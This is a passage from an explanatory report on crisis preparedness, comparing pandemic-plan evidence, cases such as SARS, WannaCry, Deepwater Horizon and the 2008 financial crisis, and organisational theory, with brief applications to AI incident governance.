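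Preparing for a severe outbreak and getting a mild one is usually safer than the reverse, because officials can cancel an order more easily than they can find a missing stockpile. But overpreparing has left some governments with large amounts of unused vaccine, and Hallett warns that repeated false alarms make the public less willing to believe the next one. Nobody can be sure in the first weeks how severe an outbreak will be, so a plan needs a stage at which officials look at the early evidence and scale the response up or down. Britain could have learned this in 2009, but Hallett found that its 2011 strategy still did not adequately consider whether a response would be proportionate.

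South Korea's response to COVID-19 drew on preparations it had made after an outbreak of MERS. In May 2015, a traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East, and it spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government then changed the law so that health officials could trace contacts using phone locations and card payments. It also created a fast route for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, when the country had a handful of COVID-19 cases, officials asked manufacturers to develop tests, and approved the first commercial kit in early February.

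MERS and COVID-19 are both coronavirus diseases, but they differ greatly. MERS killed about a third of known patients, spread in Korea mostly inside hospitals, and caused few silent infections at first. The Korean reforms were still useful because they improved general tasks, such as finding infected people and getting a test approved, which do not depend much on how deadly a virus is. A plan that covered only hospital infections would have helped less.

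The Korean case is encouraging, but it does not show that the reforms alone improved the response. Officials and the public may have taken the first reports from China more seriously because they had lived through a frightening outbreak less than five years earlier. A country that copied the laws without having had that experience might have used them later or less willingly.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

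Individual countries can be unusual, so researchers have also compared many of them. Most use the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries from 0 to 100 on their published capacities to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their international commitments and wider risks such as weak government. The first results did not support the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths per million people by July 2020 (*r* = 0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

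This was partly because better-prepared countries count their dead more completely. They also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 is much more dangerous for old people. A fair comparison has to correct for both differences.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt to explain the differences between countries in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in The Lancet. They covered 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021, using estimates corrected for under-reporting, and analysed infections per person separately from the share of infected people who died. They adjusted infections for conditions such as income, altitude and season, and the death rate among the infected for age, income, obesity and other health risks. They then tested whether the adjusted results were related to 12 measures of preparedness.

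None of the 12 had a meaningful link with either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low preparedness scores but did well on both. Trust was a better predictor. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have reduced infections worldwide by 40 per cent, and raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level might have reduced them by 13 per cent. The background conditions left about 61 per cent of the variation in infections unexplained.

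A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, reached the opposite conclusion in BMJ Global Health. They compared 183 countries using a ratio:

ratio for country *c* = excess deaths in *c* ÷ Σ (*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

Excess deaths are those above the number expected in normal years. For each age group *i*, *u*ᵢ is the American death rate from COVID-19 and *p*ᵢ is the number of people of that age in country *c*. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had at American rates.

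For example, suppose a country has 1 million old people and 9 million younger ones, and that the American death rates are 1 per cent for the old and 0.05 per cent for the young. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 + 4,500, or 14,500. If the country had 29,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 2, meaning it did twice as badly as America after allowing for age.

Before the age adjustment, preparedness and excess deaths were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.11). After it, better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths (*r* = −0.39). With income held constant, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. A 10-point difference would correspond to a ratio about 0.42 lower. The world average was 1.79, so this would be a substantial effect if preparedness caused it.

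The results for planning were weaker. Countries with better emergency planning had slightly lower ratios, but once income was included, the separate results for having a national health emergency plan and for exercising plans could easily have been chance. The strongest of the six categories was the "risk environment", which covers things like effective government, infrastructure and social stability that are useful in any crisis but not usually considered part of a pandemic plan.

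Ledesma and colleagues ran 57 tests, and some of so many are likely to look significant by chance, so they set a stricter threshold of 0.0009 for the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The overall index narrowly missed that threshold, with a *p*-value of 0.0015 after adjustment for income. The *p*-value for the risk environment was well below it.

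### Why the two studies disagree

The usual explanation is that the 2023 study corrected for age and under-reporting. This explains why it differs from the early comparisons of 2020, but not why it differs from The Lancet's, which also corrected for both and used estimates from the same source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation.

A more likely reason is that the two teams measured different outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues tested infections per person and the share of infected people who died separately, while Ledesma and colleagues tested total excess deaths. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by the share of infected people who die, so if preparedness slightly reduced each, the combined effect on deaths could be clear even if neither effect was clear by itself.

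The adjustment for income may matter too. Rich countries tend to be better prepared, so income and preparedness partly explain the same differences. Ledesma and colleagues estimated the separate effect of each in one calculation. Bollyky and colleagues first removed everything that income and the other background conditions could explain, then looked for a link between preparedness and what was left. Their method therefore attributes the shared part to the background conditions. In a simple linear model, if those conditions accounted for half of the variation in preparedness scores, the second step would find only half of preparedness's separate effect. It would be worth rerunning each team's data with the other's method.

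The 2023 result also depends heavily on whose death estimates it uses. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced the Seattle institute's figures with those of the World Health Organization or The Economist, the link with the overall index disappeared, and only the link with the risk environment remained. For countries scoring below 40, the Seattle estimates were generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets rely too much on officially reported deaths, which is plausible, since one study in Zambia found ten times as many deaths as the official count. But few of the poorest countries record deaths reliably, so all three sets of estimates for those countries come largely from statistical models. A model that assumes countries with weak health systems have more deaths could create part of the relationship the researchers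 are testing.

Several people who wrote the 2023 study also work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that helps produce the index. This makes an independent check more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss their analysis, and they published the results that went against them.

### Newer comparisons

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 59 countries with complete monthly records and index scores, to avoid relying on modelled death counts. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when the team analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. The index therefore seems largely to distinguish richer countries with strong institutions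 from the rest.

Preparedness may still have helped, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect. In the 2021 figures, countries that scored well on early detection had lower excess mortality, even after the team adjusted for economic status and the other parts of the index. Governments can build early detection, and it is useful against many diseases.

The relationship between scores and deaths also varies with timing and geography. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (*r* = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (*r* = −0.55). A briefing from PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality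 in non-island countries, but that there was no meaningful relationship in island countries, perhaps because they can close their borders whatever their score.

Age adjustment seems to matter most when researchers compare rich countries with poor ones. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) found that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of a selection of countries with detailed death records.

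Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that general capacity reduces deaths, and very little to the idea that a written pandemic plan does. None of them can show how much a plan made for one crisis helps in another. The index measures what a country has on paper, not whether its leaders use it. The United States had the highest score in the world but ranked only 41st of 57 high-income countries on Ledesma and colleagues' ratio. More importantly, every country faced the same new virus, so the studies cannot show how novelty changes the value of a plan. That would require comparing crises that were new to different degrees.

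### Which parts carry over

The case studies are more useful than the scores for seeing which parts of a plan are worth keeping. Staff and expertise carry over best to a different crisis. Epidemic modellers who have studied influenza can study another infection, and a team that knows how to trace contacts can begin work before anyone understands the disease, though it may need many more people.

Stockpiled supplies help in a different crisis when they serve a general purpose. Gloves are useful against many infections, while antiviral drugs made for influenza do nothing against a coronavirus. Legal powers are also more likely to apply to a new crisis if lawmakers define them broadly. Korea's tracing powers applied to a different disease because lawmakers had defined them by the task rather than by one disease. But broad powers are easier to misuse, which was the Cato Institute's concern about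 American emergency laws, so a government may have to accept somewhat less flexibility to limit what officials can do.

Contacts made for one crisis can also help in another if they include the right people. In England, directors of public health did not routinely sit on the local forums that plan for emergencies, because nobody invited them. A health emergency of any kind would have exposed that gap. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyber attack and COVID-19, and concludes that new rules adopted after a crisis work best when they build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The paper is mainly about international rule-making, so it is only indirect evidence about emergency response.

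A plan's assumptions about the cause, spread and severity of harm transfer worst to another crisis. They are also the hardest part of a plan to notice, because they determine which tasks planners leave out. British officials had not weighed the merits of mass contact tracing before going without it; as far as Reed knew, nobody had raised it. A plan for a stolen AI model could have the same weakness. If a model failed by accident instead, the plan's list of engineers and its power to order a shutdown might still be useful, but its assumption that there was a thief would mislead investigators. Planners could reduce this danger by noting beside each task the assumptions it depends on, so that responders know what to drop when one proves false.

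Better evidence would not be very expensive. After each emergency, an independent team could record which parts of the plan responders used as written, adapted or abandoned, and whether each part had been funded. Repeating this for floods, cyber attacks and outbreaks would show whether responders keep less of a plan as events become less familiar. For a more direct test, exercise organisers could train some teams on one scenario, give others only general practice, and then surprise all of them with a different crisis. Worse results from the scenario-trained teams would support the critics' view that plans mislead, while better results would give governments a reason to keep writing plans for events that will probably never happen.

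## Can a response network be assembled after a crisis begins?

Supporters of response networks want governments to build them in advance and commit staff time to them every year. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly a network can form without preparation. If agencies and companies can find each other and divide up the work within a few days, building a network beforehand is useful but not essential. If they can't, a government that distrusts scenario plans and hasn't built a network will have neither to rely on in an unprecedented crisis.

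Four crises give some idea of how quickly a response network can be assembled: the SARS outbreak of 2003, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the WannaCry cyber attack of 2017. Responders in all four used both old and new contacts, so it matters which contacts they already had, how long the others took to make and what harm the delay caused.

### The SARS laboratories

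SARS is the most encouraging case for assembling a response network after a crisis begins. On 12 March 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert about a severe pneumonia of unknown cause. It issued a second on 15 March, after reports of more than 150 new suspected cases from places including Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada, according to *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS*. Two days later, it had 11 leading laboratories working together to find the cause and develop a test, sharing methods and results on a secure website and in frequent teleconferences. WHO announced the cause on 16 April in *Coronavirus never before seen in humans is the cause of SARS* (2003). By then the group had grown to 13 laboratories in 10 countries.

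The laboratories spent most of that month proving that a new coronavirus caused the disease. To show that a virus causes a disease, scientists traditionally have to find it in every case, grow it in pure culture, produce the same disease by infecting a susceptible host, and find it again in that host. WHO said researchers had already been assuming for the previous three weeks that the coronavirus was responsible, so the laboratories had a strong candidate about ten days after they started working together.

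However, WHO built on existing networks. Its influenza network dates from 1952 and came to include 112 national institutions in 83 countries, according to *Challenges and Strategies of Laboratory Diagnosis for Newly Emerging Influenza Viruses*. Influenza laboratories were testing specimens from a patient in Hanoi before the first alert, and soon ruled out influenza. WHO also had an outbreak response network, whose teams were collecting clinical information in Vietnam and Hong Kong. Part of the new group's design came from the influenza network. WHO could assemble the group within five days of the first alert because it already knew which laboratories to call and they used similar methods.

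The network's contribution to identifying the SARS virus is hard to measure. *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) reports that three laboratories, in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta, isolated the virus almost simultaneously. One of them might well have isolated it without the network. The network probably helped more with confirmation, since a laboratory in Rotterdam completed the proof that the virus caused SARS. WHO attributed the speed to the collaboration, but it was announcing the success of a project it had organised.

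The serious delay in the response to SARS was in reporting it. The epidemic began in southern China in November 2002, but WHO did not receive a report of the illness for three months. *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* attributes the delay to a lack of field investigators, reference laboratory testing and openness in the region. SARS infected 8,098 people, according to *SARS Molecular Detection External Quality Assurance* (Drosten, Doerr and colleagues, 2004), and nobody can say how many of the 774 deaths an earlier report would have prevented. A quickly assembled laboratory network could not make up for the missing contact between local authorities and WHO, because the laboratories did not yet know there was anything to study.

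Identifying the virus also did less to limit the harm than WHO expected, although the improvised network did its own job very well. David Heymann, who ran WHO's communicable disease programmes, said on 16 April that doctors could now move away from isolation and quarantine towards treatments and eventually a vaccine. But local health workers contained SARS mostly with methods they already had: early isolation, contact tracing, quarantine and infection control. The epidemic was over by July.

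### WannaCry and the hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. On 12 May 2017 it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS), although the attackers had not specifically targeted the NHS. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) provides unusually good evidence of the harm caused by slow coordination.

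The health department had a plan that set out what national and local organisations should do in a cyber attack, but it had never tested the plan locally. When the attack began that morning, hospitals did not know whom to tell. Some reported it to NHS England, which oversees the health service, some to NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, and some to the local police. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 pm and became the single point of coordination at 6.45 pm. At roughly that time, an independent security researcher ended the worst of the attack by registering a web address that the software tried to contact, which stopped it from locking more computers.

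The attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption but did not report being infected. Some of these had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not arrived early enough. Earlier advice could have spared at most these 46 trusts, and perhaps fewer, because a few had some infected devices and others might have shut systems down even with good advice. NHS England estimated that the whole attack led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

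Shutting down email also cut hospitals off from the people who might have advised them. Staff improvised with WhatsApp on their own phones, and national bodies and trusts later said this had worked well. Officials telephoned the trusts' chief executives, and NHS Digital sent 54 people to help at hospitals. NHS England's IT team had no on-call arrangements, so its members came in voluntarily. Twenty of the 25 infected trusts that run acute hospitals kept treating urgent patients throughout the weekend.

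The NHS assembled a fairly effective network in about a day, partly because its staff already had each other's phone numbers and partly because the attack came on a Friday, when most family doctors' surgeries were about to close for the weekend. Technical details were harder to gather. The National Crime Agency had to collect them from every affected site because nobody held central records of the computers and network addresses the trusts used.

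NHS Digital also lacked the authority to make trusts install the update that would have protected them. It had warned them to do so in March and April. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The warning had reached the right people, so better contacts alone would not have prevented the attack.

One lesson the NHS drew was that it needed a response plan with clear roles for local and national bodies, although the department already had a plan that set out roles. Scenario planners can fairly say that rehearsing that plan would have established whom to call, while supporters of networks can say that the rehearsal would have mattered more than the document.

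### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and left a well leaking into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. BP, which was responsible for the well, had a regional spill plan that listed walruses among the sensitive local wildlife, although none live in the Gulf, and named a biologist who had died in 2005 as an expert. BP also claimed in the plan that its contractors could recover almost 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day at first, and skimming boats recovered only about 3 per cent of the oil. A decade earlier, Lee Clarke had used plans for cleaning up huge spills as an example of fantasy documents, and BP's plan fits his description closely.

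Even so, the most important relationship existed from the first day, because American law already put the Coast Guard in charge of large offshore spills and made the company pay. The wider network of about 50 federal agencies and five states was largely new. In LoBianco's two examples, the State Department became involved in case oil reached Cuba, and the Food and Drug Administration helped decide when fishing could safely resume. A thorough planner might have thought to include the Food and Drug Administration, but people usually discover during the event that they need a participant like the State Department.

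This is evidence that officials can greatly extend a network during a crisis, but it does not show how well the network worked. The account comes from Arnold Howitt, who had earlier run a four-year research programme on terrorism preparedness with Juliette Kayyem, the official who organised the coordination. It omits when each agency joined and what went wrong in the meantime.

The delay in measuring the leak is better documented. For about the first month, officials used estimates of 1,000 and then 5,000 barrels a day. In May they convened government and university scientists to measure the flow properly, and the estimate rose in stages to about 60,000, more than ten times the number responders had been planning with. The presidential commission on the spill thought the low estimates had probably impeded some of the attempts to plug the well.

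Governments could easily have named a group of this kind in advance, because they can expect to need flow measurements in any large spill. But doing so would not have ended the leak in a week, because the well was about 1,500 metres below the surface and nobody had a suitable cap ready. Better contacts could have helped engineers choose among their options, but they would still have had to build and install the equipment.

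### The financial crisis

The institutions that responded to the financial crisis had the most extensive existing relationships. Central banks and finance ministries had legal powers, expert staff and long practice in dealing with each other. In December 2007 the US Federal Reserve agreed to supply dollars to the European and Swiss central banks, which could lend them to their own commercial banks. By the end of October 2008 it had such arrangements with 14 central banks. That month, six central banks cut interest rates together.

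Central bankers could expand their cooperation within days or weeks, but new political arrangements took longer. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. The leaders of the G20 countries, whose finance ministers had met since 1999, held their first summit two months later. Governments needed more than six months to agree on a stronger permanent body, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and replaced an older forum in April 2009.

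Knowing whom to call was not always enough. On the weekend before Lehman failed, American officials hoped that the British bank Barclays would buy it. Barclays needed its shareholders' approval to guarantee Lehman's trades until the sale closed, and British regulators would not waive the requirement. Officials on both sides could reach each other easily, but they had no prior agreement on who would bear the losses. Lehman might have failed anyway, so nobody can reliably estimate how much harm the lack of an agreement caused.

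Chatham House, the London policy institute, says the response to the 2008 financial crisis was fast because institutions already existed, authority was concentrated and the way financial trouble spreads was well understood. The first explanation is convincing. The last overstates how much was understood, since banks stopped lending to each other partly because they did not know who held the bad mortgage investments. Authority was not completely concentrated either, since the US House of Representatives rejected the first version of the government's $700 billion rescue programme before Congress passed a revised one four days later.

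### Hurricane Katrina and a poultry disease

The Incident Command System should make improvisation easier, because it gives responders who have never met a place in one temporary hierarchy. *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2008) examined how the system worked in several American emergencies. Moynihan argued that the response remained a network even under a formal command, because its members still belonged to separate organisations that could dispute who was in charge. Coordination became harder as the network grew larger and more varied, and leaders had to rely on trust as well as orders.

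Hundreds of organisations responded to Hurricane Katrina, and officials did not know who all of them were or what each could contribute. Federal and state leaders disagreed about who should command the troops in Louisiana. The official responders claimed central authority but excluded companies and local residents who were organising help.

The contrasting case was the 2002 outbreak in southern California of exotic Newcastle disease, a highly contagious viral infection that kills poultry. Federal and state agriculture officials ran a joint task force. It was large, but its leading members came from a narrower range of agencies, and many of the senior veterinarians already knew each other. The task force eradicated the disease in about a year.

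The comparison suggests that a network can add a member much faster than its existing members can come to trust the newcomer. This is consistent with Baubion's view that trust comes only from regular contact. It also means that a command structure can do only so much to help strangers work together, since an organisation chart shows who gives the orders but not whether that person is competent.

The two emergencies differed in other ways, though. Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and knocked out telephones over a wide area, so even people who trusted each other could not always talk. The poultry outbreak lasted for months, which gave the task force time to correct mistakes and its members time to get to know each other. California had also dealt with the same disease in the 1970s, so the outbreak was less novel.

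The effect of network size is particularly hard to judge because worse disasters attract more helpers, so large networks would tend to accompany bad outcomes even if their size did no harm. Moynihan's case studies are more persuasive about how size causes trouble, for example when officials lose track of who is present, than about how much trouble it causes.

### Chatham House's comparison

In their Chatham House paper on AI governance, Wilkinson and colleagues call the response to the financial crisis "interventionist", the response to WannaCry "networked" and the response to COVID-19 "improvised". They judge the COVID-19 response a failure. The paper is mainly about a different question, so this judgement may not be direct evidence against waiting until a crisis to organise a response.

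The paper is about how a crisis can lead to lasting governance, meaning rules and institutions that survive it. By that standard, WannaCry counts as a success within Britain because the government centralised its cyber response afterwards, even though NHS coordination began late. COVID-19 counts as a failure because governments built few lasting international rules or institutions, even though some countries limited deaths far better than others. A poor response might even count as a success, since an embarrassing failure can create pressure for reform. The paper's results therefore cannot show which kind of response contained harm best.

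The three labels also overlap. Central bankers worked through an international network during the "interventionist" response, and hospital staff improvised during the "networked" one. Chatham House describes information-sharing during WannaCry as informal but agile and effective. The National Audit Office agrees that messaging between staff worked, but also found confusion about who was leading and whom to tell. The paper also wrongly states that more than 34 per cent of NHS trusts found their files encrypted. The auditors' 34 per cent covers every trust that suffered disruption. The attack locked 34 trusts, about 14 per cent, out of their devices.

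Mengesha and colleagues cite the paper by Wilkinson and colleagues as showing that response networks "were built during crises rather than before them". This is hard to reconcile with the text. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises speed up the use of existing channels "but rarely create them from scratch", and that the financial crisis mainly empowered existing institutions. Their Chatham House recommendations start from the same premise.

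Some evidence supports the other reading. The response to WannaCry relied on informal connections, no international institution had jurisdiction over it, and the paper describes the worldwide response to COVID-19 as reactive improvisation. The financial crisis also turned the G20 into a forum for national leaders. It is fairer to say that responders built new connections during all three crises, mostly between existing institutions. The difference matters because Mengesha and colleagues' version makes it sound as though governments have repeatedly managed without preparation. They do not draw that conclusion, and both papers advise governments to prepare their contacts in advance.

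### How far to trust the cases

Wilkinson and colleagues say their chapter is not a comprehensive audit. They attribute the success of the financial response to four conditions: the harm affected all the major economies, capable institutions existed, people understood the problem, and authority was concentrated. They say COVID-19 did not meet these conditions. But four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. If all four were present in one crisis and absent in another, comparing the two cannot show which conditions mattered.

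The wider set of cases has a similar problem, because researchers choose famous crises whose outcomes they already know. A crisis that an improvised network stops early may never become famous, which would make improvisation look worse than it is. But people who took part in a success have reasons to credit their own cooperation, as WHO did with SARS, which would make networks of all kinds look better. None of the studies has a comparison group of similar organisations that faced the same event without the contacts.

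WannaCry could have provided a test of whether contacts made before a crisis improve the response. Researchers could have asked all 236 NHS trusts which national and neighbouring staff they already knew, when they first received useful advice and how long they went without their systems. They would have had to account for how well each trust had protected its computers, because well-run trusts probably had both better protection and better contacts. Even so, such a study would have revealed more about the value of existing contacts than another account of a well-known disaster.

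### Assembly time and the speed of harm

Whether a network can be assembled quickly enough depends on how fast the harm grows. As a simple model, suppose that the harm doubles every *d* hours until responders coordinate, and that assembling them takes *t* hours. The delay then multiplies the harm by 2^(*t*/*d*). If assembly takes ten hours and the harm doubles every five, the harm quadruples. If the harm doubles every week, a ten-hour delay increases it by about 4 per cent, but a 30-day delay multiplies it by almost 20.

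Real crises grow less regularly than in the model. WannaCry would eventually have run out of vulnerable computers, and doctors were isolating SARS patients before anyone had identified the virus. But the model helps explain why a network that formed in a day was late for WannaCry, while one that took five days was fast for SARS. It also shows why the three months before WHO heard about SARS probably mattered more than anything the laboratories did afterwards.

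Chatham House judges that improvising the whole response would probably take too long in an AI crisis. That is plausible for a system that spreads through computer networks as WannaCry did, but less obviously true of something like the stray visa applications of 2026. Officials had months to assemble a response to those, but did not know they needed one until Anthropic told them, because contact was again missing between them and the people who could see the problem.

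These cases give a rough guide to what governments should arrange first. Hospital staff improvised a messaging system within hours, and WHO connected laboratories within days. But southern China took three months to report its outbreak, and NHS Digital never had the authority to make trusts install an update. Duties to report, legal powers and agreements about who pays seem to take longest to arrange, so a government with little money for preparation should probably begin with those. Contact details that work without email are also worth collecting because they cost little.

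Some of the slower work can be done before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements, which governments negotiate in advance and adopt when a crisis makes them politically possible. Their example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials led the drafting of a text to reduce the use of certain refrigerant gases years before countries agreed to it. A similar agreement for AI could specify what a developer must tell foreign governments after a dangerous failure. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, form joint rapid-response teams, since they already do research together and have agreements with some developers.

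A draft costs less than a standing network and may meet less resistance, because nobody has to give up power yet. But it helps only if leaders adopt it in time. The ozone amendment dealt with gases that do their damage over decades, so countries could take years to reach political agreement. A government facing an attack that spreads in hours would need reporting duties and shutdown powers already in force.

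## Central command or local initiative in an unfamiliar crisis

Contacts and legal powers do not settle who should make decisions once a crisis begins. Under Britain's Amber Book, rare events go to ministers, whereas hospital staff got through the first hours of WannaCry largely by deciding for themselves. Officials in the capital can compare reports from several places and send help between them, while people at the scene can see what has broken. In an unfamiliar crisis, each group has only part of the information, and there may be little time to combine it.

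### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies need central and local control at the same time. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and he classified systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if small failures can combine in ways its designers did not foresee. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others because there is little slack and no time to wait. The examples below are Perrow's:

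| | Failures follow a predictable sequence | Failures combine unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|
| **Trouble spreads fast** | Dam: central control | Nuclear plant: needs both |
| **Trouble spreads slowly** | Assembly line: either will do | University: local control |

When trouble spreads fast, decisions have to come from the top, because only people there can see the whole system, but only operators close to the failures can work out what is happening when those failures combine unexpectedly. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, Perrow calls it difficult and perhaps impossible for a system to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems were usually too centralised, because designers and managers prefer central control. He proposed redesigning the most dangerous systems or giving them up.

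Three Mile Island supports the first half of this better than the second. Four failures coincided, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, so they followed their training, cut back the cooling water and made things worse. More than half the core melted. The operators were as close to the problem as anyone could be, but the person who finally understood it arrived about two hours later. Being on the spot is apparently not enough if everyone there has learned the same wrong explanation.

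Engineers object that Perrow was too pessimistic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the only safety measure he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for instance, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. These options help designers, but responders have to deal with the system they are given. Usually the most they can do is loosen its links quickly, as NHS trusts did when they shut down their email during WannaCry.

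Another group of researchers thinks the right organisation can avoid the dilemma. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations with few accidents, and concluded that leaders can safely let the people nearest a danger act if everyone shares the same training and priorities. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists this kind of delegation among the features of such organisations, along with constant training and spare channels of communication. Dulac and colleagues reply that these operations were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. The carriers were at peace and could postpone flights in bad weather, and the researchers themselves wrote that the crews "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Responders in an unprecedented crisis don't have that knowledge, so the research is a better guide to running a dangerous technology that people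 understand than to responding to a crisis they don't understand.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the choice depends on how well people understand the danger. He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority predicts and prevents dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Banning a medicine is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. Anticipation suits dangers that people understand and can predict. If they can't predict the danger, they will probably spend money preventing the wrong things and have less left for the real emergency.

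This argument has been popular with opponents of regulation. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, uses it to defend economic growth, since richer societies can better withstand a disaster. It is also a fair argument for the general capabilities and spare capacity that crisis planners recommend.

The main objection is that a society can only learn from a failure it survives. Wildavsky accepted that governments should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but the worst failure of a new technology may be both very large and hard to predict. His advice would then favor prevention because of the failure's size, and resilience because it is hard to predict. It also helps less in settling who should decide than it first seems to. Although he described anticipation as control by "a central mind", resilience can be centrally controlled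 too. A national reserve of generators, for example, is useful in many kinds of unexpected crisis.

### Five students and a common symbol

Perrow and Wildavsky argued from cases, but psychologists had already run experiments on a much smaller version of the problem. In *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, the thesis behind a well-known 1951 paper, Leavitt (1949) divided 100 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into 20 groups of five. Each student had a card with five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards in the group. Each group had to identify the shared symbol by passing notes through slots in the partitions between students.

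Leavitt opened and closed slots to create four patterns. In the wheel, four students could write only to a fifth in the middle. In the circle, each could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing, and the Y was a chain with a fork at one end. Five groups used each pattern, and every group solved 15 problems.

A group of *n* people needs at least 2(*n* − 1) messages, because *n* − 1 messages bring the information to one person and another *n* − 1 send out the answer. For five people this is eight. The circle could in theory finish in three rounds of simultaneous messages, which is the fastest possible for five people in any pattern, but it would need 14 messages and perfect coordination. The students did not achieve this:

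| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in the last eight problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Enjoyment of the job (0–100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel groups settled into a routine by the fourth or fifth problem, while the circle groups never found a consistent one. But the wheel groups depended heavily on the person in the middle. In one group, that student mistook the incoming information for answers and passed it on, and the group struggled for several problems. The circle groups made more mistakes but corrected 61 per cent of them, a larger share than groups in any other pattern did.

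Some students discovered that, because there were only six symbols in all, they could send the one missing from their card instead of the five on it. *Communications and Group Decision-Making* (Hiltz, 1975), a review of this research, reports that centralised groups were the least likely to find this shortcut. Leavitt's own count is less clear. At least one student used the shortcut in four of the five wheel groups and only two of the five circle groups, but all five members of those two circle groups adopted it. In one wheel group, a member who suggested it was told not to use it. Central control may therefore have hindered the spread of the shortcut more than its discovery.

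### Harder problems and longer practice

In 1964 Marvin Shaw collected the results of 18 experiments of this kind. The simple problems were like Leavitt's. The complex ones involved arithmetic, arranging words, writing sentences or discussion. In one of them, a company has to move 12 desks, 48 chairs and 12 typewriters, and a truck can hold 3 desks, 25 chairs or 12 typewriters. The group has to work out how many trucks it needs (seven), with the facts divided among its members. Shaw counted the comparisons that favoured each kind of network:

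| Result | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised groups faster | 14 | 0 |
| Decentralised groups faster | 4 | 18 |
| Centralised groups made more errors | 0 | 6 |
| Decentralised groups made more errors | 9 | 1 |
| No difference in errors | 1 | 3 |

The usual explanation is that harder problems overload the person in the middle, who has more questions to answer and more reasoning to do. That person becomes a bottleneck, as the hub of a response network can. But the complex problems in these experiments were still familiar in kind. The truck puzzle has one correct answer, and everyone knows what kind of answer it is.

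Later work also suggested that the pattern may fade with practice. *A simulation study of one and two level hierarchical communication networks* (Shane, 1976) describes a 1968 experiment in which Robert Burgess gave four-person groups 800 problems each, when earlier studies had stopped after 60 or fewer. The wheel and the circle eventually worked at similar speeds, but the wheel needed 200 to 300 problems to reach its steady rate and the circle needed 500 to 600. Shane presents this as a reason to distrust the short experiments, which seems right as psychology. The short experiments may still be more relevant to crisis response, because governments don't face the same emergency hundreds of times. For that purpose, Burgess's result is better read as an argument for practising together beforehand.

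### Marbles without names

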